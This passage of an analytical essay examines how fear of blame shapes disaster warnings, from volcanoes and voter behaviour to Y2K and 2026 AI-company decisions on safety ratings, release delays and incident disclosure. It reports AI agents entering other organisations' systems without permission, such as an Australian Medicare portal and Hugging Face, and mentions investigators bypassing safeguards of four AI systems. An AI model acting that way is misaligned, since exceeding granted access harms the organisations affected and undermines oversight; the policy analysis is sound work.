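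Two problems that affect ordinary dangers also apply to unprecedented ones. First, successful prevention can look like a false alarm. Pinatubo's scientists avoided this only because evacuation doesn't stop a volcano, so the eruption still happened and confirmed their warning. Second, when people share responsibility, each may expect little blame. At Armero, a few agencies in one country shared responsibility, but if a danger threatened the whole world, governments could each blame the others.

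Wiener thinks the best argument for acting in advance is that people cannot learn from experience, rather than that the danger is uncertain. A town that underestimates ordinary floods can build a higher levee after the first one, but nobody can correct a policy after a catastrophe that leaves no survivors. The public usually worries more than experts about vivid risks, but Wiener expects the reverse for these catastrophes, so an official who waits for voters to demand action could wait indefinitely.

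His earlier review of two books on catastrophe (Wiener, 2005) shows how small a risk of extinction can justify a precaution. One of the books, by the American judge Richard Posner, puts the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, assuming 12 billion present and future lives at only $50,000 each. A precaution costing $1 billion is then worthwhile if it removes a risk of more than 1 in 600,000. At the $7 million per life that US regulators used, and counting only the 6 billion people then alive, the threshold falls to 1 in 42 million. No system of penalties could reproduce such a threshold, and nobody can estimate probabilities that small with any confidence, so it would be hard to prove that an official had ignored one.

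Wiener also sees dangers in taking every warning seriously. As people consider less and less likely catastrophes, the number they can imagine grows until setting priorities becomes almost impossible. Some precautions also create catastrophic risks of their own. An attempt to deflect an asteroid, for example, could break it into many pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth. An official may therefore have good reasons for refusing to act on a speculative danger, and observers could wrongly attribute the refusal to fear of blame.

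### Votes for relief and votes for prevention

Researchers cannot observe how voters would treat officials after a world-ending disaster, so they study how voters respond to spending on ordinary ones. The best-known evidence comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, in which Healy and Malhotra combined data on federal spending, disaster damage and presidential votes for US counties over five elections. They compared each county with itself at other elections and allowed for national swings, so lasting differences between counties, such as a coastal one in Florida and a farming one in Ohio, cannot explain the results.

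Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per resident in the three years before an election was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a gain as large as the one for relief. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

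Healy and Malhotra estimated the value of preparedness by testing whether counties suffered less damage after spending more on it. A 1 percent increase in spending over two election cycles was associated with about 0.1 percent less damage in the next cycle. Because damage was much larger than spending, each dollar spent saved about $7.37 in that cycle. Their figure of $15 includes later savings, adjusted for interest and for projects wearing out.

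These figures are imprecise. The statistical margin of error alone allows savings from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar spent in the first cycle. The figures are also averages for projects that the government chose to fund, and the next project on the list may be worth less. Even the low end of the range suggests that the government spent too little.

It is less clear that voters are short-sighted. When Healy and Malhotra separated direct payments, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, from relief for whole communities, such as debris removal, they found that only direct payments won votes. Voters may have been rewarding politicians for sending them money. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending went to individuals, so Healy and Malhotra could not test whether voters would also reward preparedness spending paid directly to them. Preparedness projects that began and ended within one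 presidential term won no more votes than the rest, which is evidence against the theory that voters value preparedness but credit the wrong president.

The study also has some direct evidence about blame. Officials at FEMA, the federal emergency agency, said that it had shifted its focus towards relief partly because of the criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake in 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, which had concentrated on failures to help victims.

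### Newer evidence about voters

Later research supports the finding about relief better than the conclusion about prevention. *Make it Rain?* (Gasper and Reeves, 2011) found that voters punish presidents and governors for severe weather damage, but respond more strongly to what those leaders do about it. An official can therefore recover some support by responding well to a disaster, which weakens her incentive to prevent it.

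Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study that attributed opposition to preparedness to missing or wrong information about its benefits, rather than to a lack of personal experience with disasters. But there may be little opposition to explain. Gilens and colleagues point out that when Americans in the same study were asked to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, the median answer gave preparedness 48 percent. That is a far larger share than the government gives it.

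Gilens and colleagues surveyed people about imaginary governors, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, while others had refused to. Increasing prevention spending won 3.3 times as much support as increasing relief spending. The share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points when the governor increased prevention spending and by 1.5 points when the governor increased relief spending.

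Ballot measures are a harder test than surveys because voters commit real money. Gilens and colleagues found that voters passed 9 of 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness (82 percent), compared with 75 percent of state referendums overall. With so few measures, the difference is less than one referendum. Politicians also choose when to hold these votes, often soon after a disaster.

Both teams use the same California referendum as evidence. In 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, 64 percent of voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, although experts had called the state's levees a "ticking time bomb" well before the hurricane. Gilens and colleagues take the result as evidence that voters will pay for prevention, while Healy and Malhotra take it as evidence that they will do so after a vivid disaster somewhere else. The referendum is consistent with both views, but neither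 view would help with a danger that has no vivid example.

Public interest in prevention can also fade quickly. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named levees and other flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent named hurricane protection as their top concern. The second question allowed only one answer, which exaggerates the drop but probably doesn't account for all of it. In Gilens and colleagues' 2023 follow-up survey, support for prevention spending was 6.6 points lower than in 2021, about twice the drop in support for relief, although people still preferred prevention overall.

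In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, says that officials who expect voters to punish prevention "are wrong". He adds the conditions that the spending is not wasteful, both parties support it, and officials explain why it is needed. Those conditions are much easier to meet for a levee than for a precaution against something that has never happened.

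### Threats that attract too much attention

Some rare dangers receive a great deal of funding. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government spent heavily on preventing attacks on passenger jets. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters' attention to airline security was perhaps excessive, and note that people can see the security measures every time they fly. Wiener acknowledges research in which people exaggerated rare and dreaded risks while neglecting routine ones.

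A government can overreact to the last disaster while neglecting the next one, because money for a vivid threat can come at the expense of a less vivid one. Federal spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election. When a large programme of firefighter grants, mostly connected with terrorism, is included, the total rose from $1.75 to $3.55.

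Public pressure can add to this. The economist Kuran and the law professor Sunstein describe availability cascades, in which talk about a risk makes it seem more plausible, which leads to more talk. They accept that cascades sometimes do good, but they want civil servants better protected from mass demands for new regulation. An official who resists a cascade risks a very harsh reaction if the danger turns out to be real.

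The 1976 swine flu campaign is the clearest case of early action against a rare catastrophe, and it counts against the claim that officials always neglect unlikely disasters. It is weaker evidence about unprecedented disasters, because officials feared a repeat of the 1918 flu pandemic.

### The year 2000 problem

The year 2000 computer problem had no such precedent, and governments and companies acted on it anyway. Many older programs stored years as two digits to save memory. A program that read "00" as 1900 could miscalculate ages, interest payments or delivery dates, or stop working. Organisations spent years checking and repairing their systems, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Common estimates put the worldwide cost of this work in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

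The quiet New Year did not show whether the repairs had prevented a disaster or there had never been much danger. Suppose that a real danger and a negligible one were equally likely beforehand, and that repairs had a 95 percent chance of preventing a disaster if the danger was real. A quiet New Year would then lower the probability that the danger was real only from 50 to 49 percent.

Countries that had done little could provide a better test. Sceptics noted that some, including Italy, had started late and spent less, but also had few serious failures. If a country that made few repairs had only a 20 percent chance of escaping a real danger, its escape would lower the probability that the danger was real from 50 to 17 percent. But such countries often depended less on computers, and some of their software came from foreign suppliers who had already corrected it. If this raised their chance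 of escape to 80 percent, the probability would fall only to 44 percent. The strength of the sceptics' argument therefore depends on how much the late starters benefited from repairs that others had paid for.

Unlike volcanologists, engineers could set the clock forward on a copy of a system and see whether it failed. These tests found real faults, but they could not show how much harm all the faults would have caused together, or whether it would have been cheaper to let some systems fail and then repair them.

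Wiener mentions the episode in passing while warning against sorting catastrophes into "real" and unreal ones. He would instead compare the expected loss with the cost of precautions before the event, as the p > C/L rule does. That is the right way to judge the people who paid for the repairs, but the quiet New Year gives very little evidence of whether the expected loss exceeded the cost.

Neglecting the problem was also personally risky. Everyone knew the date, so managers could not expect to leave the problem to a successor. Each system had an owner, and its failure would have been easy to trace to the people who had ignored the warnings. Companies also stood to lose their own money. These risks may explain why so many organisations acted without a past disaster to prompt them, though the cost of a breakdown could have been reason enough.

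### When each error is more likely

Fear of blame is most likely to favour inaction when a danger has no familiar precedent and no known date, and when precautions place visible burdens on people who will complain. It is also more likely to do so when no particular person has to act, or when the worst outcome would leave nobody to hold an inquiry. The evidence is strongest for the visible burdens, since mayors, ministers and scientists in several of the cases openly worried about them. The argument about disasters that leave nobody to hold an inquiry is logically sound, but no historical case can test it.

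Officials are more likely to overreact after a recent disaster, when a written warning names them as its recipient, or when other people bear most of the burden of acting. A president who demands that nobody die, as Giscard d'Estaing did in Guadeloupe, can have the same effect even without a recent disaster.

A single danger can combine features from both groups. Nobody living near Pinatubo had seen it erupt, but the scientists' film of other eruptions showed officials what an eruption could do. A danger would be harder to make vivid if there were no similar events to film, but a written warning could still expose an official to blame for ignoring it.

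## How AI companies and governments decide whether to escalate

Companies that build advanced AI systems also write many of the warnings about them. They test the systems, decide whether the results are alarming, and lose sales if they delay a product. The scientists at Pinatubo, by contrast, had not created the danger they measured, and other people paid for the evacuation. Critics can accuse an AI company of hiding a danger to protect its profits if it stays quiet, or of inventing one to attract attention if it speaks up.

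No AI system has yet caused a disaster on the scale of Armero, so nobody knows how harshly the public would punish a company or government that missed the warning signs. The evidence comes from smaller decisions, mostly in 2026, about how to rate a model, whether to release it and when to tell outsiders about an accident.

### GPT-2 and the first charge of hype

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a small research laboratory, announced GPT-2, a program that could continue any passage of text a user gave it. OpenAI published a small version but withheld the full one because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Anima Anandkumar, who then led machine-learning research at Nvidia, said OpenAI was hyping the danger and making its work harder to reproduce.

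OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer-science graduates had published a copy about as large as the full version in August, so OpenAI's restraint cannot by itself explain why the widespread lies it feared didn't appear. The decision was a false alarm, but it did little harm. It delayed a research tool that earned no money by nine months, and OpenAI had described the delay as partly an experiment in how to publish AI research responsibly.

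The accusation of hype has lasted much longer than the delay. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, a late-2026 Tech Trenches blog post about OpenAI's rival Anthropic, a software developer complains of hearing "this song since 2019".

### Precautionary ratings

AI companies have since written rules that tie precautions to what a model can do. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4. The safeguards made the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) harder to steal and blocked help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need these safeguards. It had ruled out that need for earlier models but could not do so for Opus 4.

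OpenAI took the same approach. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it treated a programming model as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a High model could make large-scale cyberattacks much easier. A "Critical" model, the next level up, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

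On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI rated the model Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), so by its own judgement the August warning about the model's abilities was correct. Two days later, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

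A "cannot rule out" standard makes false alarms much less embarrassing. A volcanologist who predicts an eruption looks foolish if none comes, but a company that says it cannot rule out a dangerous ability is wrong only if it could have ruled it out at the time. At a blame ratio of 4, a company that cares only about blame will escalate when it puts the probability of danger above 20 percent. If cautious wording removes nine-tenths of the blame for a false alarm, that threshold falls to about 2.4 percent.

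The standard also works because the response is fairly cheap. A filter that refuses certain questions lets the company keep selling the rest of the product, so C, the cost of protection, is lower than if it withheld the model, and the social threshold is lower too. Anthropic gave a practical reason of this kind in 2025, when it said that adopting safeguards early would simplify releases and give it time to reduce the safeguards' effect on ordinary users.

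Doubt alone does not lead to caution. At the L'Aquila meeting in 2009, Boschi also said he could not absolutely rule out a strong earthquake, but residents still heard that there was no danger. Unlike the Italian commission, the AI companies had decided beforehand what to do if they were unsure.

The phrase "cannot rule out" has a serious drawback: it could describe a 1 percent or a 40 percent chance. A company that never gave a probability cannot later report a lower one when it wants to relax a precaution. The swine flu advice in 1976 had the same problem. If nobody uses Astra for a catastrophic attack, outsiders won't know whether the safeguards prevented one or the danger was small all along, much as with the year 2000 repairs.

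An unnecessary precaution burdens users even if nobody blames the company for it. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that biologists joke about how strict the company's biological safeguards are, and that rivals sometimes use this against Anthropic when competing for customers.

### Hype and the price of delay

David Sacks made the best-known accusation of hype while he was the White House's AI adviser. In May 2025 he said Anthropic habitually gave the press "the most sensationalist version of what could be a legitimate concern". That October he accused it of fear-mongering to win regulation that would hurt smaller companies. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects these remarks approvingly. Sacks accepted that loss of control and mass unemployment were legitimate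 worries, but said there was no evidence for the level of alarm.

To accuse an AI company of hype is to claim that F is negative in the formula for the personal threshold, F/(F + M), because the company gains more from the publicity of a false alarm than it loses from the ridicule. Such a company would raise the alarm at any probability, so the public could learn nothing from its warnings. One test of the accusation is whether the company gives up anything valuable when it warns.

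In a post on X in October 2026, Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially. The company had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. Constantin adds that Anthropic now says a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matches Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If so, the lead was short and therefore valuable, but the delay gave defenders only a few months' head start.

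On 30 November Amodei announced a further delay at Anthropic, which would postpone the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argued that AI companies should slow down without stopping. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, which Amodei said had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he said no particular incident had prompted the training delay, and that six weeks was substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

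The developer at Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original date or the new one. Anthropic had also told investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. It released updated versions of two of its best models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so the products that earned money that quarter were not late. These are fair reasons to doubt how much Anthropic sacrificed, but they don't show that it sacrificed nothing. The developer accepts that Anthropic probably moved something, since a false statement to investors would be legally risky.

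Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's essay, but the rise is weak evidence of how the market judged his warning, and so weak support for the theory that alarms pay. An index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, so index funds had to buy it whatever Amodei wrote. Investors who had read the October filing also already knew about the delay.

Other critics think Anthropic is doing far too little. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks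 that getting to very low risk would require many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. A company in Anthropic's position can expect some people to blame it for overreacting and others for underreacting, whatever it does.

A short delay could be worthwhile even if it lowered the chance of an AI disaster only slightly. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Suppose that a six-week delay would cost it 1 percent of a year's revenue at that rate, or about $670 million, and that an AI disaster would cost society $1 trillion. The delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than about 1 in 1,500. The 1 percent and the $1 trillion are guesses, and the delay would lower the risk much less if a more careless rival took the lead.

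### Accidents that companies disclosed late

In 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, repeatedly entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. Most of these accidents happened while companies were testing the agents. Unlike decisions about whether to warn of a possible emergency, these decisions came after the event, so the company only had to choose when to tell people.

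KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the dates when the companies disclosed several of these accidents. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack gives the date of the attack, and the Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's earliest breach was in April.

| Accident | Event | Discovery by the company | Public disclosure | Lag from event to public disclosure |
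|---|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September, by the prime minister | 97 days |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 8 to 10 days |
| Anthropic models entered three organisations' systems | From April | During a review of 141,000 test runs | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
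| Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems | May | Date unclear | 18 September | About 4 months |
| An Anthropic model submitted forms on a live US government site | May and August | Date unclear | October | 4 to 5 months for the earliest |

These delays are not unusual. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems, counted 59 public incidents in which agents did unintended harm. The median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Manifold could count only incidents that somebody eventually disclosed, so the true median may be longer.

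The Medicare case is the best documented, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the timeline. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent entered the portal and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

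The public learned of this breach after 97 days. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to discover it, during a review of billions of agent runs. At least another 29 days passed before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The prime minister's office heard nine days later, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public five days after that. If OpenAI's account is true, more than half of the delay came from failing to detect the breach, which fear of blame cannot explain.

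The 29 days are harder to defend because OpenAI knew of a weakness in a government system that someone else could have used in the meantime. On 1 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the Australian deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and critics faulted the company for not raising the breach there, according to HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. Nine days later OpenAI sent a five-paragraph message to a public tip inbox that agency staff checked once a day. OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI to write parts of the message.

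The released documents come from the Australian government, so they cannot show what OpenAI's executives were thinking, including whether Altman wanted to avoid an embarrassing conversation. He may not have known about the breach, and the email looks like an ordinary report of a software flaw, which security staff would normally send to an inbox like that.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the breach at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. HotNews.ro quotes him as saying that the company should have informed those affected much earlier. Altman's absence spared OpenAI some of the publicity, according to Pearlman (2026) in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Kwon's apology shows that OpenAI was responding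 to blame by October, but not that fear of blame had caused the delay in August.

The Australian officials were slow too. Services Australia did not notice the email for almost 36 hours and took until 15 September to confirm the weakness. The messages also show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. This is the clearest written evidence in the case that anyone was thinking about publicity. But the staff had a good reason to want to control the timing, because an announcement before the repair could have attracted other attackers.

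The chance of exposure may explain why some accidents came out faster than others. If a company cares only about blame, and expects three times as much if someone else exposes an accident as it would get for reporting it, it will stay silent as long as it thinks the chance of exposure is below one in three. Hugging Face had already detected and announced the attack on its systems, so exposure was very likely, and OpenAI came forward a day after it linked its agents to the attack. The owners of the Medicare portal had not noticed anything, and Google disclosed its accident after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

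This pattern is suggestive, but the motive is inferred in every case. The Hugging Face attack was also much larger and more urgent. Anthropic's July disclosure fits the pattern less well, because the company found those breaches by searching its own records. Companies can have legitimate reasons to wait, such as finding the cause and repairing the weakness. Jack Nelson, a security executive at the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that a company may need to contact the people who use the affected software before it tells the public. That could justify keeping the Medicare breach from the press for a month, but not keeping it from the Australian government.

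Reporting an accident promptly doesn't protect a company from criticism. In October Anthropic told the US government that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website when it should have used a practice form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that officials processed none of the applications and that the department said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic's disclosure still led to headlines about "Anthropic breaches" and a demand from the White House that companies disclose incidents immediately. A company that gets this response to a harmless accident may hesitate to report the next one, just as an official may hesitate after a false alarm.

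### The motives companies admit to

Anthropic listed penalties for both errors in the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public. It warned that failing to manage AI safety risks could hurt its brand and finances, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that it also said people could sue it over harm its models cause. But Tech Trenches quotes its warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue.

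These passages document that Anthropic worries about its reputation, lawsuits and lost sales, but they don't show that these worries changed any particular decision. Companies that sell shares routinely list every risk they can think of, partly because investors could sue over one they left out. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would pay for safety, whereas Amodei's essay a month later drew attention to the cost. Readers have reason to treat both documents with some caution, because investors prefer to hear that safety is cheap and people who worry about AI prefer to hear that the company is making sacrifices.

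Employees are another source of evidence because they can see choices that outsiders cannot. After Anthropic's listing, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI told the news site Axios that they feared their leaders would put profit before safety, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic replied that it might hold back "even when it costs us". The staff were anonymous, and fearing that leaders will put profit first is different from having seen them do it.

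Companies that hold back a model often document a technical motive. On 28 September news broke that OpenAI had stopped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour. Albanese had announced the Medicare breach four days earlier, so OpenAI may also have feared criticism if a new model caused another accident, though this motive is inferred from the dates. The researchers' concerns would have been a sufficient reason to wait even if nobody had criticised the company.

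### What governments say they fear

American officials have been the most open about the danger of doing too much. On 29 September President Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Sacks, who had by then left the White House, had argued in August against requiring federal tests before companies release a model, saying they would "slow us down horribly" and let China win. His argument is about C, since a precaution does more harm if it also gives a rival country the lead. If he is right about China, the social threshold for acting is higher, and a government could reasonably wait longer without any fear of blame.

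Some members of Congress have tried to increase the blame for waiting. In November government investigators reported that they had bypassed the safeguards of four popular AI systems and gotten help planning attacks. Senator Maggie Hassan responded that if Congress did nothing, a major AI-assisted attack was "a question of when – not if", according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until next year, IBTimes UK reports. Statements like these will make it harder for a legislator who blocks a safety law to claim later that nobody warned Congress. The scientists at Pinatubo used a similar tactic when they reminded local politicians that they might be liable for failing to act.

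The White House's demand for immediate disclosure came ten days after Trump's promise. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, describe it as a more active stance. The demand and the promise are compatible, because reporting an accident burdens a company much less than delaying a model. A government that fears both false alarms and missed warnings has good reason to start by requiring reports.

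In Britain, the fear of missing a disaster has become more prominent. In late November, a cyberattack locked people out of the online systems for claiming pensions and benefits. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that AI had helped the attackers. He called for "global guardrails", according to ASPI's *Anthropic cracks quantum-safe maths — in theory* (2026), citing the *Guardian*. He also disclosed a warning from the government's AI Security Institute that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Earlier that month, Britain's cyber security centre had said the country should prepare for a possible AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure within two years, according to 24 Chasa's *С помощта AI извършили кибератаката срещу британското министерство на труда*.

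Burnham made the institute's warning public, so he can be blamed if he does little and a disaster follows. Sencer's memo put Ford in the same position in 1976, although Ford's aides feared a leak, whereas Burnham chose to publish the warning. It is less clear how much Burnham's call for global guardrails will hurt him politically. They require other countries to agree, so he can support them without yet deciding how far to restrict companies in Britain.

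Australian ministers have mostly complained about missed warnings. Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long" to reveal the Medicare breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). Marles said security measures must stay "well ahead of the technology's capabilities" (UA.News, *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security*, 2026). On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations from its review of the breach. It accepted all of them, including compulsory incident reports (Computertrends, *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*).

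Where the companies are based may explain some of these differences. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so the United States would lose jobs, tax revenue and influence if it slowed them down. Australia would lose less, and the agency that the agent entered was Australian. In 2009 governments likewise gave different weight to an influenza alarm depending on what it would cost them. This explanation is an inference, and no minister has given it as a reason. The Australian statements also came just after a breach at home, when fear of another was bound to be high.

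### Plans for an AI emergency

The incidents of 2026 were small enough that officials could take weeks to respond. If a company lost control of a system that was still doing damage, officials might have only hours. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report from the policy research institute RAND Europe, divides the response into detecting the problem, escalating it to people who can act, and containing the damage. It recommends that companies and governments agree on warning signs and lines of communication before an emergency.

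The Medicare breach shows why escalation needs planning. OpenAI was slow to detect the breach, and news of its email then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator. At Armero, too, officials knew about the danger but had not decided how to pass on a warning. A phone line that was always staffed would have helped in both cases, whether or not people feared blame.

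The United States has begun to set up such channels. In October the White House asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for AI companies to report breaches and other incidents. A day later, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training, according to Hoefer. Amodei mentions a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting incidents.

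Even with a communication channel, people must decide when to use it and when a company should shut a system down without waiting for advice. Suppose an engineer on a night shift sees signs that a group of AI agents has escaped its limits. Stopping them would cost the company $5 million, and an uncontrolled attack would cost society $1 billion. She should stop them if the chance of an attack is above 0.5 percent. But if she thinks only of herself and expects as much blame for a needless shutdown as for a missed attack, she will wait until the chance reaches 50 percent.

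## Institutions that change who is blamed

The engineer on the night shift would stop the agents much sooner if her company had promised in writing that nobody would punish her for a needless shutdown, because she would have less to lose personally from a false alarm. Other rules give decision-makers more to lose personally from a missed warning, or improve the estimate of the danger. Governments and professions have tried all three approaches, and some of these rules can make officials wait longer.

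### Triggers agreed in advance

An official takes less personal risk if everyone has agreed beforehand how likely a disaster must be before she acts. That rarely happens with volcanoes. Marzocchi and Woo (2007), in *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation*, wrote that a few individuals usually decide subjectively whether to evacuate, with little quantitative help. They proposed combining eruption probabilities with a cost-benefit rule at Vesuvius, and extended the idea to nearby Campi Flegrei in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics* (2009).

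Woo (2008), in *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*, put the rule in a form that residents can understand, as the proportion of evacuees who would owe their lives to the evacuation. Let s be that proportion if the volcano erupts, c the cost of moving one person, and V the value of a life. Dividing both sides of the usual rule by the number of evacuees gives

p × s > c/V.

If evacuation costs about $4,650 per person, as in Guadeloupe, and a life is valued at $1 million, the ratio of cost to value (c/V) is about 1 in 215. Officials should evacuate if doing so would save, on average, more than one evacuee in 215. *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* (2023) uses the same kind of figure, a break-even probability of death. People will still argue about the value of a life, but they can do so when there is no emergency.

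Humanitarian agencies have gone further by tying money to forecasts. In forecast-based financing, a Red Cross society and its donors agree on a forecast threshold, a list of actions and a budget. When the forecast crosses the threshold, the money is available without another appeal. Erin Coughlan de Perez and colleagues described in 2016 how the Uganda Red Cross chose its flood triggers. For each action, they asked how often the agency was willing to act "in vain". Handing out water containers costs little and does no harm if the river stays low, so it can have a lower trigger than moving families. The agreement reduces the blame for a false alarm because the donors have already accepted that some will occur. It also makes inaction harder to defend once the forecast crosses the threshold.

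The best evidence of benefit comes from Bangladesh. In July 2020 the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to more than 23,000 households along the Jamuna river when forecasts predicted severe flooding. Ashley Pople and colleagues found that recipients were 36 percent less likely than similar households to go a day without eating during the flood. The study was not a randomised trial, and because the predicted flood came, it cannot show whether donors would stay patient after several false alarms.

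A trigger can also fail to go off. Malawi bought drought insurance that paid out when a computer model estimated that enough people had been affected. In the drought of 2016, the model estimated that about 21,000 people were affected, while millions needed food. Farmers had switched to a faster-growing maize than the model assumed. The insurer paid $8.1 million months later. Officials who rely on a trigger therefore need permission to act when it is plainly wrong, which brings back some of the personal risk that the trigger removed.

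### Who estimates and who decides

Two weeks after the L'Aquila earthquake, the Italian government set up an international commission of ten geoscientists to advise on earthquake forecasting. In *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011), Jordan, Chen and colleagues recommended that an independent panel evaluate forecasts and report directly to the head of Civil Protection. They also recommended public protocols specifying which precautions to take when the probability of an earthquake crosses a given threshold. This would make scientists accountable for the probability estimate and officials accountable for their response to it.

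Holding scientists responsible only for their forecasts mainly improves those forecasts. A scientist who expects blame for whatever happens next has a reason to shift the probability towards the safer answer, as Civil Protection's spokesperson accused Italian scientists of doing in 2013. If she has to answer only for her forecasts, other people can check them. The day after the L'Aquila earthquake, Italy's geophysics institute began producing 24-hour aftershock forecasts as an experiment, and Jordan and colleagues report that the forecasts tracked the sequence well. Aftershocks are frequent enough to test a forecaster within weeks, but destructive earthquakes are too rare for that.

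Low probabilities are a bigger problem. Jordan and colleagues note that the chance of a large earthquake rarely exceeds 1 percent a day, even when it has risen enormously, and that nobody had a formal method for using such numbers to decide what to do. The seismologist Leila Mizrahi says that current models cannot forecast large earthquakes with high probability. The probability might never reach a threshold for evacuating a city, so the protocols would need cheaper steps, such as inspecting cracked buildings.

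The commission also wanted Civil Protection to publish probabilities continuously, even in quiet periods. Residents would then see a rise from very unlikely to unlikely, and an official would find it harder to tell them there was no danger. There is some reason to doubt the commission's independence, because Guido Bertolaso, whose agency had handled the tremors, appointed it. Its preface also thanks both him and Mauro Dolce, who was later tried and acquitted. But its advice would have made the agency's conduct easier to criticise.

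### Graded alerts

A graded alert scheme provides intermediate steps between no warning and evacuation. Japan had such a scheme at Mount Ontake, where an eruption killed at least 58 hikers on 27 September 2014. The alert was at level 1, "Normal", and level 2 would have kept people away from the crater.

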